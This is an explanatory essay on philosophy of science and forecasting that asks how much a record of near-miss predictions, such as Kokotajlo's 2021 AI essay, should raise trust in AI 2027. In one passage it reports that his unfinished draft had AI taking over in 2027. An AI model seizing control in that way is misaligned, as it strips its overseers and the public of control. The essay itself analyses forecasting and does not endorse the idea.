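# How much weight a record of near-miss forecasts should give to new predictions

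## The question and the terms it needs

Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) is a year-by-year story of how artificial intelligence (AI) would develop up to 2026, and much of it came close to what happened. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a second story, in which AI passes the human level during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than any person. Scott Alexander, one of its five authors, began *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, with the earlier essay's record. "He got it all right," he wrote of Kokotajlo, and then, "Okay, not literally all." He offered that record as a reason to take the new scenario seriously.

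A track record is the set of a forecaster's or theory's past predictions together with what happened. A near miss is a prediction that was wrong as stated but close to what happened in amount, date or kind. Many forecasters and scientific theories have track records that consist largely of near misses, and it is hard to say how much such a record should raise anyone's confidence in the next prediction from the same source. When an interviewer asked Kokotajlo this question in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," which leaves a wide range of possible weights.

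The argument from the record to the new prediction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The forecaster's past predictions came close to what happened.
2. Coming that close is unlikely without some insight into the subject.
3. The same insight applies to the new question.
4. So the new prediction deserves trust.

Each premise needs its own test. If one fails, the argument fails, though the new prediction may still be right for other reasons. *AI 2027* lists "previous forecasting successes" as one of its grounds, alongside trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI.

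Even the first premise involves judgment. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the 2021 essay "got many things wrong" but was surprisingly successful overall, and they count US controls on chip exports to China among its successes. Astral Codex Ten counts the same controls among the essay's errors, because the essay predicted them for mid-2024 and they came in late 2022. Both descriptions are fair because a near miss is partly a success and partly a failure, and whoever adds up the record has to decide how to count it.

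The second premise has to rule out both luck and the possibility that the predictions were easy. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had reasoned about the obvious next steps for existing technology, extrapolated trends in AI model size that other people had studied, and "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years." A baseline forecast, meaning a prediction from a simple rule such as "the trend continues", might have done as well. A rival forecast, meaning another person's prediction of the same outcomes at about the same time, might have too. The 2021 essay challenges anyone who later holds its errors against the author to produce an equally detailed story of their own from 2021.

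The conclusion is also a matter of degree, and the prediction we are asked to trust has changed since the scenario appeared. In the November forecast *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

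### A true theory or a reliable method

A good record can be evidence for a theory or for the person or method that produced it. The philosopher Patrick Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, separated the two with a thought experiment. One subject watches 99 tosses of an apparently normal coin, then reports the results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. Another subject writes down 100 results beforehand, ending in heads, and the first 99 tosses match. Both subjects now assert the same sequence, and the same 99 tosses support it. The people Maher asked gave heads on the 100th toss a probability of around one half in the first case and near one in the second. They reasoned that 99 correct predictions are strong evidence that the second subject has a reliable way of predicting the coin, even if nobody can say what it is.

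Maher found the same thing in the history of chemistry. Dmitri Mendeleyev's periodic table of 1871 covered 62 elements, and from its gaps he predicted three more in detail. Chemists were sceptical because they had little respect for looking for patterns among the elements. When John Newlands had tried it a few years earlier, someone asked him whether he had thought of arranging the elements alphabetically. Then the newly discovered gallium matched one of Mendeleyev's descriptions, and chemists became much more confident in his other predictions. Gallium added very little data to the 62 elements already in the table. On Maher's account, the chemists had learned something about the method, so they took its remaining predictions more seriously.

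Kokotajlo's record could count as evidence for the theory behind his 2021 essay or for the method he used to write it. The theory was, roughly, that programs which predict text would turn into chatbots, then into systems that reason in writing, then into agents that carry out tasks on their own. The method was to write a history of 2022, take it as given, write a history of 2023, and so on. *AI 2027* reuses the method, and more of the theory than a reader of the first essay might expect. In a later comment under that essay, Kokotajlo explained that his unfinished draft for 2027 had AI taking over that year, and that the trends behind the published part already implied it. He suspected that many readers who didn't expect a takeover for 20 years had agreed with the published part without noticing that implication.

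It matters whether the record supports the forecaster's theory or the forecaster's reliability. A theory of how language models turn into agents could be right up to 2026 and still be little help in predicting what happens once AI does the research. A reliable forecaster might drop the theory at that point and continue to predict well.

### How a novice can use an expert's record

Most people who hear about such a forecast cannot check the reasoning behind it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) took up the general form of this problem, in which two supposed experts disagree and a layperson with no reliable opinions on the subject has to decide whom to believe. He considered five kinds of evidence the layperson might use: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including their credentials), signs of interest or bias,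 and past track records. He thought track records might be the best of these.

To mark someone's past answers, one needs to know the right answers, and a novice by definition does not. Goldman's solution was that a novice may be unable to check a statement at one time but able to check it at another. He called statements "esoteric" when only experts can tell whether they are true, and "exoteric" when anyone can. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. It was esoteric to ordinary people in 2000, but on the day itself anyone on the street in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up. If someone repeatedly makes statements that are esoteric at the time, and they repeatedly turn out true, a novice can infer that this person has information and a way of using it that the novice lacks, even without knowing what the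 information is.

Goldman also replied to the worry about luck, arguing that many questions have too many possible answers for guessing to work. A doctor who finds the right drug has picked it out of tens of thousands, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had indefinitely many sequences of steps to choose from.

However, his examples, such as a patient recovering or a spacecraft landing, are all clean successes. Near misses weaken the argument in two ways. First, the more answers count as close, the more likely a guess is to match one, a point that the psychologist Paul Meehl built into a theory of how much credit a prediction earns. Second, the novice has to judge closeness, which may take expertise the novice lacks. The 2021 essay predicted that AI would play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. A program called Cicero reached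 roughly that level in 2022, but by Kokotajlo's recollection only against people who did not know they were playing a machine, so somebody has to decide whether that counts. Other predictions have stayed esoteric long past their date. The essay predicted a flood of AI propaganda, and Kokotajlo told Collier that he had basically missed on this, but that the effect might be as large as he had forecast without anyone outside the bot farms being able to tell.

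Goldman made modest claims for his solution because novices only occasionally know the records of the experts they are judging. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. But Goldman thought trust could spread from the few people whose records are known, because they can train and vouch for others. By that reasoning, some of Kokotajlo's credit could pass to his co-authors, to the extent that they share his information and methods.

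Goldman counts the ability to answer new questions in one's field as part of being an expert. The third premise would follow from this if it were clear where the field ends. *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), an older, half-joking Slate Star Codex post by Alexander, defines the field as broadly as possible. He suggested finding good economists by looking for the ones who believed that people had reached the Americas before the Clovis culture when this was still a fringe view, since whatever let them sort good claims from bad in archaeology should work in economics too.

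The evidence on AI supports narrower boundaries. Nardo checked the 2021 essay claim by claim in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) and concluded that its technical forecasts had held up, while most of its political and cultural ones had not. Todd reported in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. Kokotajlo sees a difference even among technical forecasts, because *AI 2027* forecasts fewer years ahead than his first essay did but has to get more technological transitions right, including AI that speeds up its own development.

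### Three kinds of near miss

A prediction can get the amount wrong. The 2021 essay predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, but Kokotajlo says the number was already in the billions early that year. This kind of error is easy to measure if the prediction included a number. Kokotajlo also expected new chip factories to open faster than they did, but he told Collier that those predictions were too vague to show how wrong he had been.

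A prediction can get the date wrong. The clearest example is Diplomacy, a milestone the essay placed in 2025 and Cicero reached three years earlier. The chip controls are a less clear case, because the essay's entry for 2024 says that China and the United States are "in a full-on chip battle now", which is compatible with a battle that began in 2022. The date is wrong only if the entry means that the controls would start in 2024.

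Errors of amount and date often occur together. A forecast that assumes too fast a pace overstates how much will happen by a given date, and it also predicts that a given amount will be reached too early. For example, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and later raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

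A prediction can also name the wrong event of the right kind. Kokotajlo's essay predicted capable AI agents by the middle of the decade, and they arrived. It also predicted that companies would build them by training language models to play large numbers of games. The companies instead trained them on mathematics, coding and web research, and Kokotajlo called his version "totally wrong". Because he got the outcome right but the explanation wrong, the prediction supports his reputation as a forecaster more than the theory he was using. This category is also the easiest to stretch, because nearly any two events are of the same kind if one describes the kind loosely enough.

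*AI 2027* was never expected to be exactly right. The forum post that announced it expressed high uncertainty and the hope that the story would "rhyme with reality". By that standard, a good set of near misses would be a success.

### Probabilities, scores and Bayes factors

The 2021 essay describes one future and attaches no probabilities to it. A probability forecast states how likely an outcome is, for example a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow. Such a forecast cannot be a near miss in the sense above, because a dry day does not show that 70 percent was wrong. We need a collection of probability forecasts to judge them.

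Calibration is the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70 percent chance, about 70 of them should happen. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says "50 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives people no help in telling which days will be wet.

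The Brier score can distinguish between equally well-calibrated forecasters. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80 percent forecast of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. The forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. A colleague who says 90 percent on half the days and 10 percent on the others, and sees rain at those rates, is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09.

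A single forecast can still do badly. Lifland and colleagues estimated that in November 2026 AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up at least that large. If the estimate is right, that forecast scores at least (0.04 − 1)² ≈ 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1. The forecast would also have been too low, which counts against attributing their errors simply to overexcitement.

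A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the observed record is under one hypothesis than under another. If, for example, a forecaster with real insight would produce a record as good as Kokotajlo's 60 percent of the time, and one without it 20 percent of the time, the Bayes factor is 60/20 = 3. Multiplying the odds one would have given before seeing the record by this factor gives the new odds. Someone who thought insight had a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. Someone who started at 1 percent would move only to about 3 percent. In Maher's coin example, the Bayes factor between a perfect predictor and a guesser is 2^99, a 30-digit number, which is large enough to overcome almost any starting doubt. Near misses in a forecast about society never produce a Bayes factor close to that size.

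The 43 percent is the probability that the forecaster has insight. Suppose the new prediction has a 60 percent chance of coming true if the forecaster has insight that carries over to it, and a 10 percent chance otherwise. Without the record, the prediction's overall probability would be 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 20 percent. With the record, it is about 31 percent. These numbers are invented to show where each premise enters the calculation. A less impressive record, or one that guessers could easily match, would bring the Bayes factor closer to 1. If the insight does not carry over to the new question, the 60 percent falls to 10, and the record does not change the prediction's probability.

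## Risky predictions and predictions made in advance

A correct prediction is weak evidence of insight if almost anyone could have made it. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a confirmation should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, meaning one that would probably fail if the theory behind it were wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains, he considered a prediction risky if people who had never heard of the theory would have expected something that contradicted the theory.

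### The 1919 eclipse

Popper's best-known example is a test of general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. In this theory the sun's gravity bends light, and light that just grazes the sun should turn by 1.75 arc seconds (an arc second is 1/3,600 of a degree). Isaac Newton's law of gravity, together with the assumption that light has mass, gives only 0.87 arc seconds. If gravity had no effect on light, the deflection would be zero. The sun's glare normally hides the stars near it, but a total eclipse on May 29, 1919, made them visible. Astronomers photographed them from Sobral in Brazil and from the island of Principe off West Africa to find out which of the three numbers was right.

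Two sets of photographs supported Einstein. A third, from Sobral, appeared to contradict him, but the astronomers discarded it because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror.

Popper was impressed that Einstein's theory was incompatible with "results which everybody before Einstein would have expected." A deflection that was clearly zero, or clearly 0.87 arcseconds, would have refuted it. The risk depended on predicting a specific number. If Einstein had predicted only that light bends, a deflection of 0.87 arcseconds would have fit his theory as well as Newton's. Popper contrasted Einstein's theory with those of Marx and Freud, whose followers, in his view, could explain any event after it happened, so no event could count against them.

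Popper's account does not explain why a theory's track record should affect how much we trust its new predictions. He accepted David Hume's argument that past observations cannot make a theory even probable, so he said only that scientists should "tentatively accept" a theory that survives its tests. But if a theory's successes give no reason to expect another, there seems to be little reason to accept it, even tentatively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Popper could not reconcile this advice with Hume's argument.

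### Salmon's principle and rain in April

Paul Meehl kept Popper's idea of risk but allowed successes to build up credit. He called his rule Salmon's principle, after the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Nalborczyk's *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* gives the 1990 wording, in which a theory "gets money in the bank" mainly by predicting facts that would be improbable without it. Meehl reasoned that, if we want to understand causes, we should not attribute an orderly pattern to a "damn strange coincidence". *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025), an online summary of the same 1990 article, quotes him as counting both near misses and outright successes among these coincidences. He also proposed a numerical index for the credit that each success or near miss earns.

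Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, illustrated the idea with an imaginary theory of the weather. If the theory predicts only that it will rain sometime next April, and it does, nobody would be impressed. If it names the seven days in April on which it will rain and gets them all right, people would start to take it seriously. If it also predicts the amount for each day, such as 1.7 inches on April 4 and 2.3 inches on April 9, and comes within a reasonable tolerance every time, they would think the theory must have considerable merit.

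The risk of a prediction grows quickly as it becomes more detailed, as a rough calculation shows. In most places, some rain in April is almost certain. But there are 2,035,800 ways to choose seven days out of 30, so a guesser who knew only that seven days would be wet would have about one chance in two million of naming them all. If the plausible amounts for each day ran from 0 to 3 inches and a prediction had to come within a tenth of an inch, a guess at one day's rainfall would succeed about one time in 15, and seven such guesses would all succeed about one time in 170 million. Wet days actually come in runs, and small amounts are more common than large ones, so an informed guesser would do better, but still very badly.

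Meehl also considered a theory that predicts rain on exactly seven days in April without naming the days. He thought people would be slightly impressed if it were right but would suspect luck. Their suspicion would be reasonable, because if April usually has about seven wet days, someone who knows this can predict seven every year and be right in perhaps one year out of six.

Popper's followers and Bayesians explain differently why the detailed prediction is better, but Meehl pointed out that they reach the same result. If a theory makes an outcome certain, the Bayes factor in its favour is 1 divided by the outcome's probability without the theory. The factor is barely more than 1 for predicting rain in April, about 6 for predicting seven wet days, and about two million for predicting the right seven days.

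Meehl said that even the most detailed success would suggest only that the theory has considerable verisimilitude, or closeness to the truth. He suspected that all theories are literally false.

### Why better measurement can make a test easier

The risk in a prediction also depends on how well the result can be measured. Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, noticed that better measurement makes tests harder to pass in physics but easier in psychology.

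Physicists usually predict a number. As their instruments improve, fewer possible results agree with the prediction, so a worthless theory is less likely to pass the test. Suppose a deflection could plausibly be anything from 0 to 2 arc seconds. A number picked at random would agree with a measurement accurate to within 0.3 arc seconds about 30 percent of the time. If the measurement were accurate to within 0.03 arc seconds, the number would agree about 3 percent of the time.

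Psychologists usually predict only that one group will score higher than another. They then use a significance test, which calculates how often chance would produce a difference as large as the observed one if the groups were equal. Meehl argued that groups of people are practically never equal. He and his colleague David Lykken analysed data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, covering 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, religious preference, interest in woodworking and liking for school. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91 percent of the pairs of variables.

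A large enough study will nearly always find some difference, and only its direction is in doubt. Meehl imagined pairing theories with experiments at random, so that no theory had anything to do with its experiment. Half of the theories would still predict the right direction. In a very small study, a worthless theory passes the usual test only about 5 percent of the time, because random variation hides the real differences. As the study grows, the theory's chance of passing rises toward 50 percent. A success that a worthless theory would have 50 percent of the time has a Bayes factor of at most 2.

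The statistician Andrew Gelman would rather have psychologists respond by building the best models they can, and improving them as the data show where they fail, than by imitating physics. In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), he wrote that strong models of human behaviour are gross oversimplifications and that nobody expects them to fit reality.

Forecasts about technology often have the weak form Meehl described. A prediction that next year's AI models will write better code than this year's is likely to be right, and a more sensitive benchmark makes the improvement easier to detect. A more sensitive benchmark makes the test harder only if the forecaster specifies how much the models will improve.

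Meehl also objected to counting successes against failures. Reviewers in psychology would typically call a theory fairly well supported if it passed seven tests out of ten. Meehl thought the three failures seriously damaged such a theory, because a false prediction can refute a theory by logic alone, while a true one can never prove it. If each test has a 50 percent chance of success, a worthless theory would also pass seven or more out of ten about 17 percent of the time. Meehl's objection has less force against a forecaster, because nobody expects a forecaster to be infallible. But we still need to know how many of the ten predictions a guesser would have got right.

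### When a success counts for more than a failure

Popper wanted scientists to say in advance which results would make them give up their theory. Meehl admitted that he could not always do so. He theorized that a dominant gene predisposes people to schizophrenia, but the psychological tests for detecting carriers were imperfect. On his theory, half of a patient's siblings should carry the gene. If a test flagged 80 percent of carriers and 10 percent of other people (invented figures), it should flag 45 percent of the siblings. Meehl would count a result of 45 percent in favour of his theory, but he might blame the test for a very different result. He worried that this looked like "heads I win, tails you lose", which Popper accused astrologers of playing.

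The philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks there is nothing wrong with this. In *Heads I win, tails you lose?*, she argues that Meehl and many other followers of Popper have confused two questions. Her own standard is severity. A claim has passed a severe test if the result fits the claim and such a good fit would have been improbable had the claim been false. These conditions cover only passing a test, so to count a failure against the claim, we have to ask separately whether the test would probably have succeeded if the claim were true.

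The eclipse test meets the first standard better than the second. Some of the Sobral photographs were too blurred to give astronomers a decent estimate of the deflection. Mayo says that if all the photographs had been that bad, the astronomers would have reported no deflection, and they would have been right to blame their instruments and keep Einstein's theory. The deflection they found was still evidence for the theory. Popper had written that the theory would be refuted if the effect were "definitely absent", but the instruments of 1919 could hardly have shown that. Precise measurements came only in the 1960s, from radio observations of quasars, and by then failing to find any deflection would have counted heavily against Einstein.

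Bayes factors show the same asymmetry. Suppose an experiment would find an effect 30 percent of the time if the effect is real, and 1 percent of the time if it is not. Finding the effect gives a Bayes factor of 30 in favour, which would raise the probability that it is real from 50 percent to about 97 percent. Not finding it gives a factor of 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71, which would lower the probability from 50 percent to about 41 percent. If one result would raise our confidence, the opposite result has to lower it, but it can do so very slightly.

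Mayo's criticism of Meehl is partly unfair, because Meehl reached a similar conclusion later on the same page. He wrote that a successful precise prediction supports both the theory and the assumptions about the test. If both were badly wrong, their errors would have to cancel out to produce the right number, which would be a very strange coincidence.

Kokotajlo's forecast of a flood of AI propaganda may be a prediction of this kind. If outsiders are unlikely to detect such propaganda, the fact that they haven't seen a flood counts only weakly against him. It also earns him no credit, and any forecaster can say afterwards that a missing effect was hard to see. The blurred photographs were a good excuse because astronomers could tell they were blurred without knowing whether Einstein was right.

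### Does the prediction have to come first?

Many people think it matters when a successful prediction was made, as well as how improbable it was. In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes asks us to choose between two financial advisers. Both have detailed theories that explain how prices moved over the past five years, but one offered his before the five years began and the other came up with hers afterwards. Most people would rather hire the one who made his predictions in advance.

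Accommodation is the philosophers' term for building a theory to fit known results, as the second adviser presumably did. Predictivism is the view that results support a theory more strongly if it predicted them than if it accommodated them. Barnes calls this a paradox because the preference for prediction seems obviously right but makes a theory's support depend on its author's biography. Two scientists could have the same theory and data, yet one would have better evidence because of what she knew when she thought of the theory.

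John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impressed only "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes argued that people who propose a theory before they see the data usually have other reasons for believing it, and those reasons combined with the data make a stronger case than the data alone. If the theory was only a guess, Keynes said, proposing it before seeing the data adds nothing to its value.

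Maher's coin example, in which only the subject who wrote the tosses down beforehand seems able to predict them, suggests that making a prediction in advance can matter even when we don't know the predictor's reasons. To prove this, he assumed for simplicity that a method is either completely reliable or no better than chance. Suppose the initial probability that the subject has a reliable method is one in a million. A guesser gets 20 tosses right about one time in a million, so after 20 correct predictions, a reliable method and luck are about equally probable explanations. The chance that the next prediction is right rises from 50 to about 75 percent. After 30 correct predictions, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of a reliable method. A subject who reads back results he has already seen will match them whether or not he has such a method, so his Bayes factor is exactly 1 however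 long the list is.

The advantage disappears if we already know how good the method is. It can even reverse. Maher imagined an experimenter who tosses the coin 100 times in secret. If the last toss was heads, she shows the subject the first 99 results. If it was tails, she asks him to predict all 100. If he predicts all 100 and says the last toss was heads, anyone who knows the experimenter's rule can be sure he is wrong about that toss.

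A completely reliable method never misses, so in this simple version a single wrong prediction would rule it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Maher later extended his proof to degrees of reliability, which are needed to assess any record of near misses. For example, if a good method is right 90 percent of the time, then correctly predicting 18 tosses out of 20 still favours it over guessing by a factor of about 1,600.

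The historical evidence is mixed. Maher relied on the reception of Mendeleyev's periodic table, and the historian Stephen Brush agreed that making the predictions in advance had helped the table gain acceptance. John Worrall and Eric Scerri disputed even that case. Brush also concluded that scientists gave the bending of starlight no extra weight for having been predicted in advance, although it was Popper's main example.

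### When the reasoning is open to inspection

Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the first 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. In this version, we expect the pattern to continue whether the subject predicted the tosses or reported them afterwards, because we can see the pattern ourselves. In the original example, the results looked random, and only the subject's success gave us a reason to think the tosses were connected.

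Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober reached a similar conclusion about scientific models. Real data contain errors, so even a good model should not fit them perfectly. A model with many adjustable parameters, which are numbers the modeller can set to improve the fit, can follow the errors as well as the real pattern. This overfitting makes the model fit past data very well but predict badly.

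In their example, Penny Predictor builds a theory from the first part of a data set and then predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator sees all the data before she builds hers. If we know nothing else about the two theories, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

If we can examine both models, however, we may not need to know who predicted what. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate how well a model will predict new data:

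log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. Suppose Annie's model has eight parameters and a log probability of −47, while Penny's has two and a log probability of −50. Annie's model fits the data better, but it scores −55 and Penny's scores −52, so Penny's should predict better. Hitchcock and Sober argue that once we have these scores, it makes no further difference who predicted the data and who accommodated them.

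Roger White's 2003 account implies that inspection cannot completely replace prediction. He compared a theorist to an archer whose aim may be more or less reliable. If she designed her theory to fit the data, he argued, that explains the fit, and we learn nothing about her aim. If she did not, her success is evidence that her way of choosing theories tends to lead to true ones. White thinks this matters even to experts who know all the evidence, because they can't be completely sure how reliable their instruments and their own standards of reasoning are, and a successful prediction is evidence about those as well.

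Barnes thinks philosophers should ask why theorists believe a theory, regardless of how they invented it. When a respected scientist endorses a theory without relying on a particular result, other scientists can infer that she has some other reason to believe it. If the result then turns out as the theory predicts, it supports her reason as well as the theory. Prediction is a matter of degree on this account, because a scientist can endorse a theory more or less strongly. This makes Kokotajlo's 2021 essay hard to assess, because it has a clear date but no probabilities to show how firmly he believed each part of the story.

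White and Barnes also disagree with Hitchcock and Sober about how much a fully informed expert should care when a prediction was made. The disagreement matters less for everyone else. Goldman's novice cannot calculate an Akaike score or judge a forecaster's background beliefs, but can check when a forecast appeared. White says it is uncontroversial that successful prediction can be a sign of other good qualities in a theory.

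One argument in favour of accommodation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Finnur Dellsén, is that data are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated if they came before the theory. Someone who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to find it, and forecasters who grade their own near misses have a similar motive to be generous.

### Models tested on past data

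Checking a real prediction can take years, so forecasters often test a model on the past instead. They fit it to the data up to a certain year and see how well it reproduces what happened next. These results were already known, so by Maher's reasoning the test might seem to count for nothing.

Counting only predictions made in advance would be too strict. Worrall (2014) argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that it matters whether the theorist needed the evidence to build the theory, and that the order of theory and evidence does not matter in itself. In his favourite example, light from a sodium lamp passes through two slits and produces a pattern of light and dark fringes, whose spacing physicists can use to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. They cannot then also count those fringes as evidence that light is a wave. But once they know the wavelength, the theory makes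 definite predictions about other experiments with sodium light, and those are real tests even if someone did the experiments long ago.

Worrall applies the same reasoning to a famous prediction in physics. In 1819 Augustin Fresnel submitted an essay on the wave theory of light to a competition. One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, worked out that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disk, which seemed absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Worrall argues that the spot was strong evidence because it followed from the theory's basic idea without any adjustment, and that it would have been just as strong if people had known about it for a century.

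Colin Howson's analysis shows how much adjusting a theory to fit a result can count against it. Suppose two theories are equally probable before we learn a result. One implies the result outright. The other has a parameter with ten equally likely settings, only one of which gives the result. The modeller can choose that setting and match the result perfectly, but that version had only a tenth of the theory's original probability. After the result, the theory that needed no adjustment is ten times as probable as its rival.

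The same data can sometimes be used both to build a hypothesis and to support it. Mayo gives the example of averaging a class's test scores. The scores determine the hypothesis about the average, but they are also excellent evidence for it, because the calculation would have given a different answer if the true average were different.

A search through many hypotheses is more dangerous. She also discusses a study that compared a long list of infant experiences, such as nursing and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. It found some high correlations, but with so many comparisons a few were likely to appear by chance. The same happens when a modeller tries many versions of a model on past data. If a worthless version has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 independent versions passes is about 64 percent. A reader who sees only the winning version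 will think the modeller took a much bigger risk of failure than they did.

A test on past data can therefore count for nearly as much as a real prediction if the modeller did not use the test period to set the parameters or choose the model. The test counts for more if the model has few parameters, and if the modeller fixes the procedure beforehand, runs the test once and publishes the result whatever it is. If the modeller kept adjusting the model until it passed, the good fit is little evidence that the model is right. It is often hard to tell which happened, and philosophers disagree about important cases. For climate models, Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argue that predictivism fails, while Mathias Frisch defends a weak form of it.

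A theorist who knows a result may fit a theory to it without meaning to, even when the data are held back. Someone in 2026 who builds a model of AI progress using only data from before 2022 still knows that chatbots became popular, that AI agents followed and which trends kept going, and is unlikely to choose a model that misses all this. It is safer to find the simple rules published by the end of 2021, such as trend lines, and extend them to 2026 unchanged. If the modeller includes the rules that failed as well as those that worked, this is as good as a set of real predictions, because nobody in 2021 could have adjusted the rules to fit later events.

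## How much credit a near miss earns

Under Popper's logic, a near miss earns no credit. If a theory implies that a measurement will fall between 0.1 and 0.3, a result of 0.4 shows that the theory is false as stated, just as a result of 0.9 would. Scientists rarely judge theories this way, and Meehl thought they had good reason not to. In 1990 he proposed a formula for how much credit a near miss should earn.

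Meehl suspected that all theories are false in some respect. If so, better instruments will eventually reveal an error in every numerical prediction. In *Cliometric Metatheory* (1992), he therefore shifted attention from whether a theory had passed its tests to whether it had come so close that its success would be a strange coincidence if the theory were worthless. A worthless theory's predictions could land anywhere, so repeated near misses would be almost as strange as repeated hits.

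How surprising a near miss is depends on how far off the prediction could have been. As *Appraising and Amending Theories* points out, an error of 1,000 miles is terrible in an estimate of the distance between two cities but very small in an estimate of the distance from the sun to Alpha Centauri, another star system. Meehl compared errors with the plausible range, the span of outcomes people considered possible beforehand. He called this range the Spielraum, a German word the Vienna Circle philosophers had used for the same idea. According to *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, its limits can come from the definition of a scale (such as a test marked from 0 to 20), physical facts (such as the heights of the shortest and tallest people alive), or general background knowledge.

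### Meehl's index

Meehl called his formula a corroboration index:

C = (1 − D/S) × (1 − I/S)

S is the width of the plausible range, and I is the width of the interval the theory predicts. D is the distance from the result to the nearest edge of that interval, or zero if the result falls inside it. The first factor measures how close the prediction came, and the second measures how much of the plausible range the theory ruled out, which Meehl called the theory's intolerance.

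For example, suppose a theory predicts that a person's IQ is between 111 and 114, and we consider anything from 55 to 145 plausible. The predicted interval is 3 points wide and the plausible range is 90. If the person scores 120, the prediction misses by 6 points, and C = (1 − 6/90) × (1 − 3/90), or about 0.90.

The index can rank a wrong prediction above a correct one. Suppose the plausible range runs from −1 to 1, so S = 2. Theory A predicts a result between 0.1 and 0.3, and Theory B predicts only a result above 0. The result is 0.4.

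- Theory A misses by 0.1 and tolerates an interval of 0.2, so C = (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855.
- Theory B is right but tolerates half the range, so C = (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

Meehl thought that scientists already judged theories this way. He argued that when they call a prediction "remarkably precise" or "highly accurate", they are usually combining how narrow it was with how close it came. In his view, they give more credit to a theory whose narrow prediction misses slightly than to one whose correct prediction covers much of the possible range.

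The score is the product of the two factors, so a theory that tolerates the whole range has no precision and scores 0 however accurate it is. A theory that predicts an exact number scores 1 if it is right, and its score falls in proportion to its error. Theory B, which predicts only a direction, can score at most 0.5.

Meehl summarised a track record by averaging C over all the tests and reporting the number of tests alongside, since the average doesn't show it. A theory with ten perfect scores would have the record (1, 10). He left open whether to count only results that met a minimum standard of replication, such as two findings from different laboratories.

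The average can also hide differences between records. One forecaster misses each of ten precise predictions by a tenth of the plausible range. Another gets nine exactly right and misses the other by the whole range. Both average 0.9, although nine exact successes would be much less likely by chance. Meehl's fuller summary of a record adds the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. It is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.3 for the second.

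The average also doesn't show whether the successes came from different areas. Meehl wanted a separate index for this, because he thought scientists were right to be impressed by theories that made predictions in many kinds of settings. Followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, for example, could predict the detailed shape of an animal's learning curve but declined to explain a large body of earlier experiments on rats in mazes. A forecaster may likewise have twenty near misses that all depend on one trend, so a single piece of luck could account for all of them.

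### Closeness to the truth

Meehl's argument assumes that a false theory can be close to the truth. This closeness, called verisimilitude, is surprisingly hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) introduces the problem using the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight. The statement that there are nine is false, but it is much closer to the truth than the statement that there are nine billion. It is arguably even closer than some true statements, such as "the number of planets is either less than or greater than nine." Theory A has the same kind of advantage over theory B.

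Popper tried to define verisimilitude by comparing everything that follows from each theory. On his definition, one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences without having more false ones, or fewer false consequences without having fewer true ones. By "more" true consequences, he meant that one theory has all the other's true consequences and additional ones.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. For example, if we add the true statement that Saturn has rings to the false theory that there are nine planets, the new theory gains a true consequence. But it also implies that "there are nine planets and Saturn has rings," which is false and did not follow from the old theory. Any truth we add to a false theory will combine with its errors in this way to create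 new false consequences.

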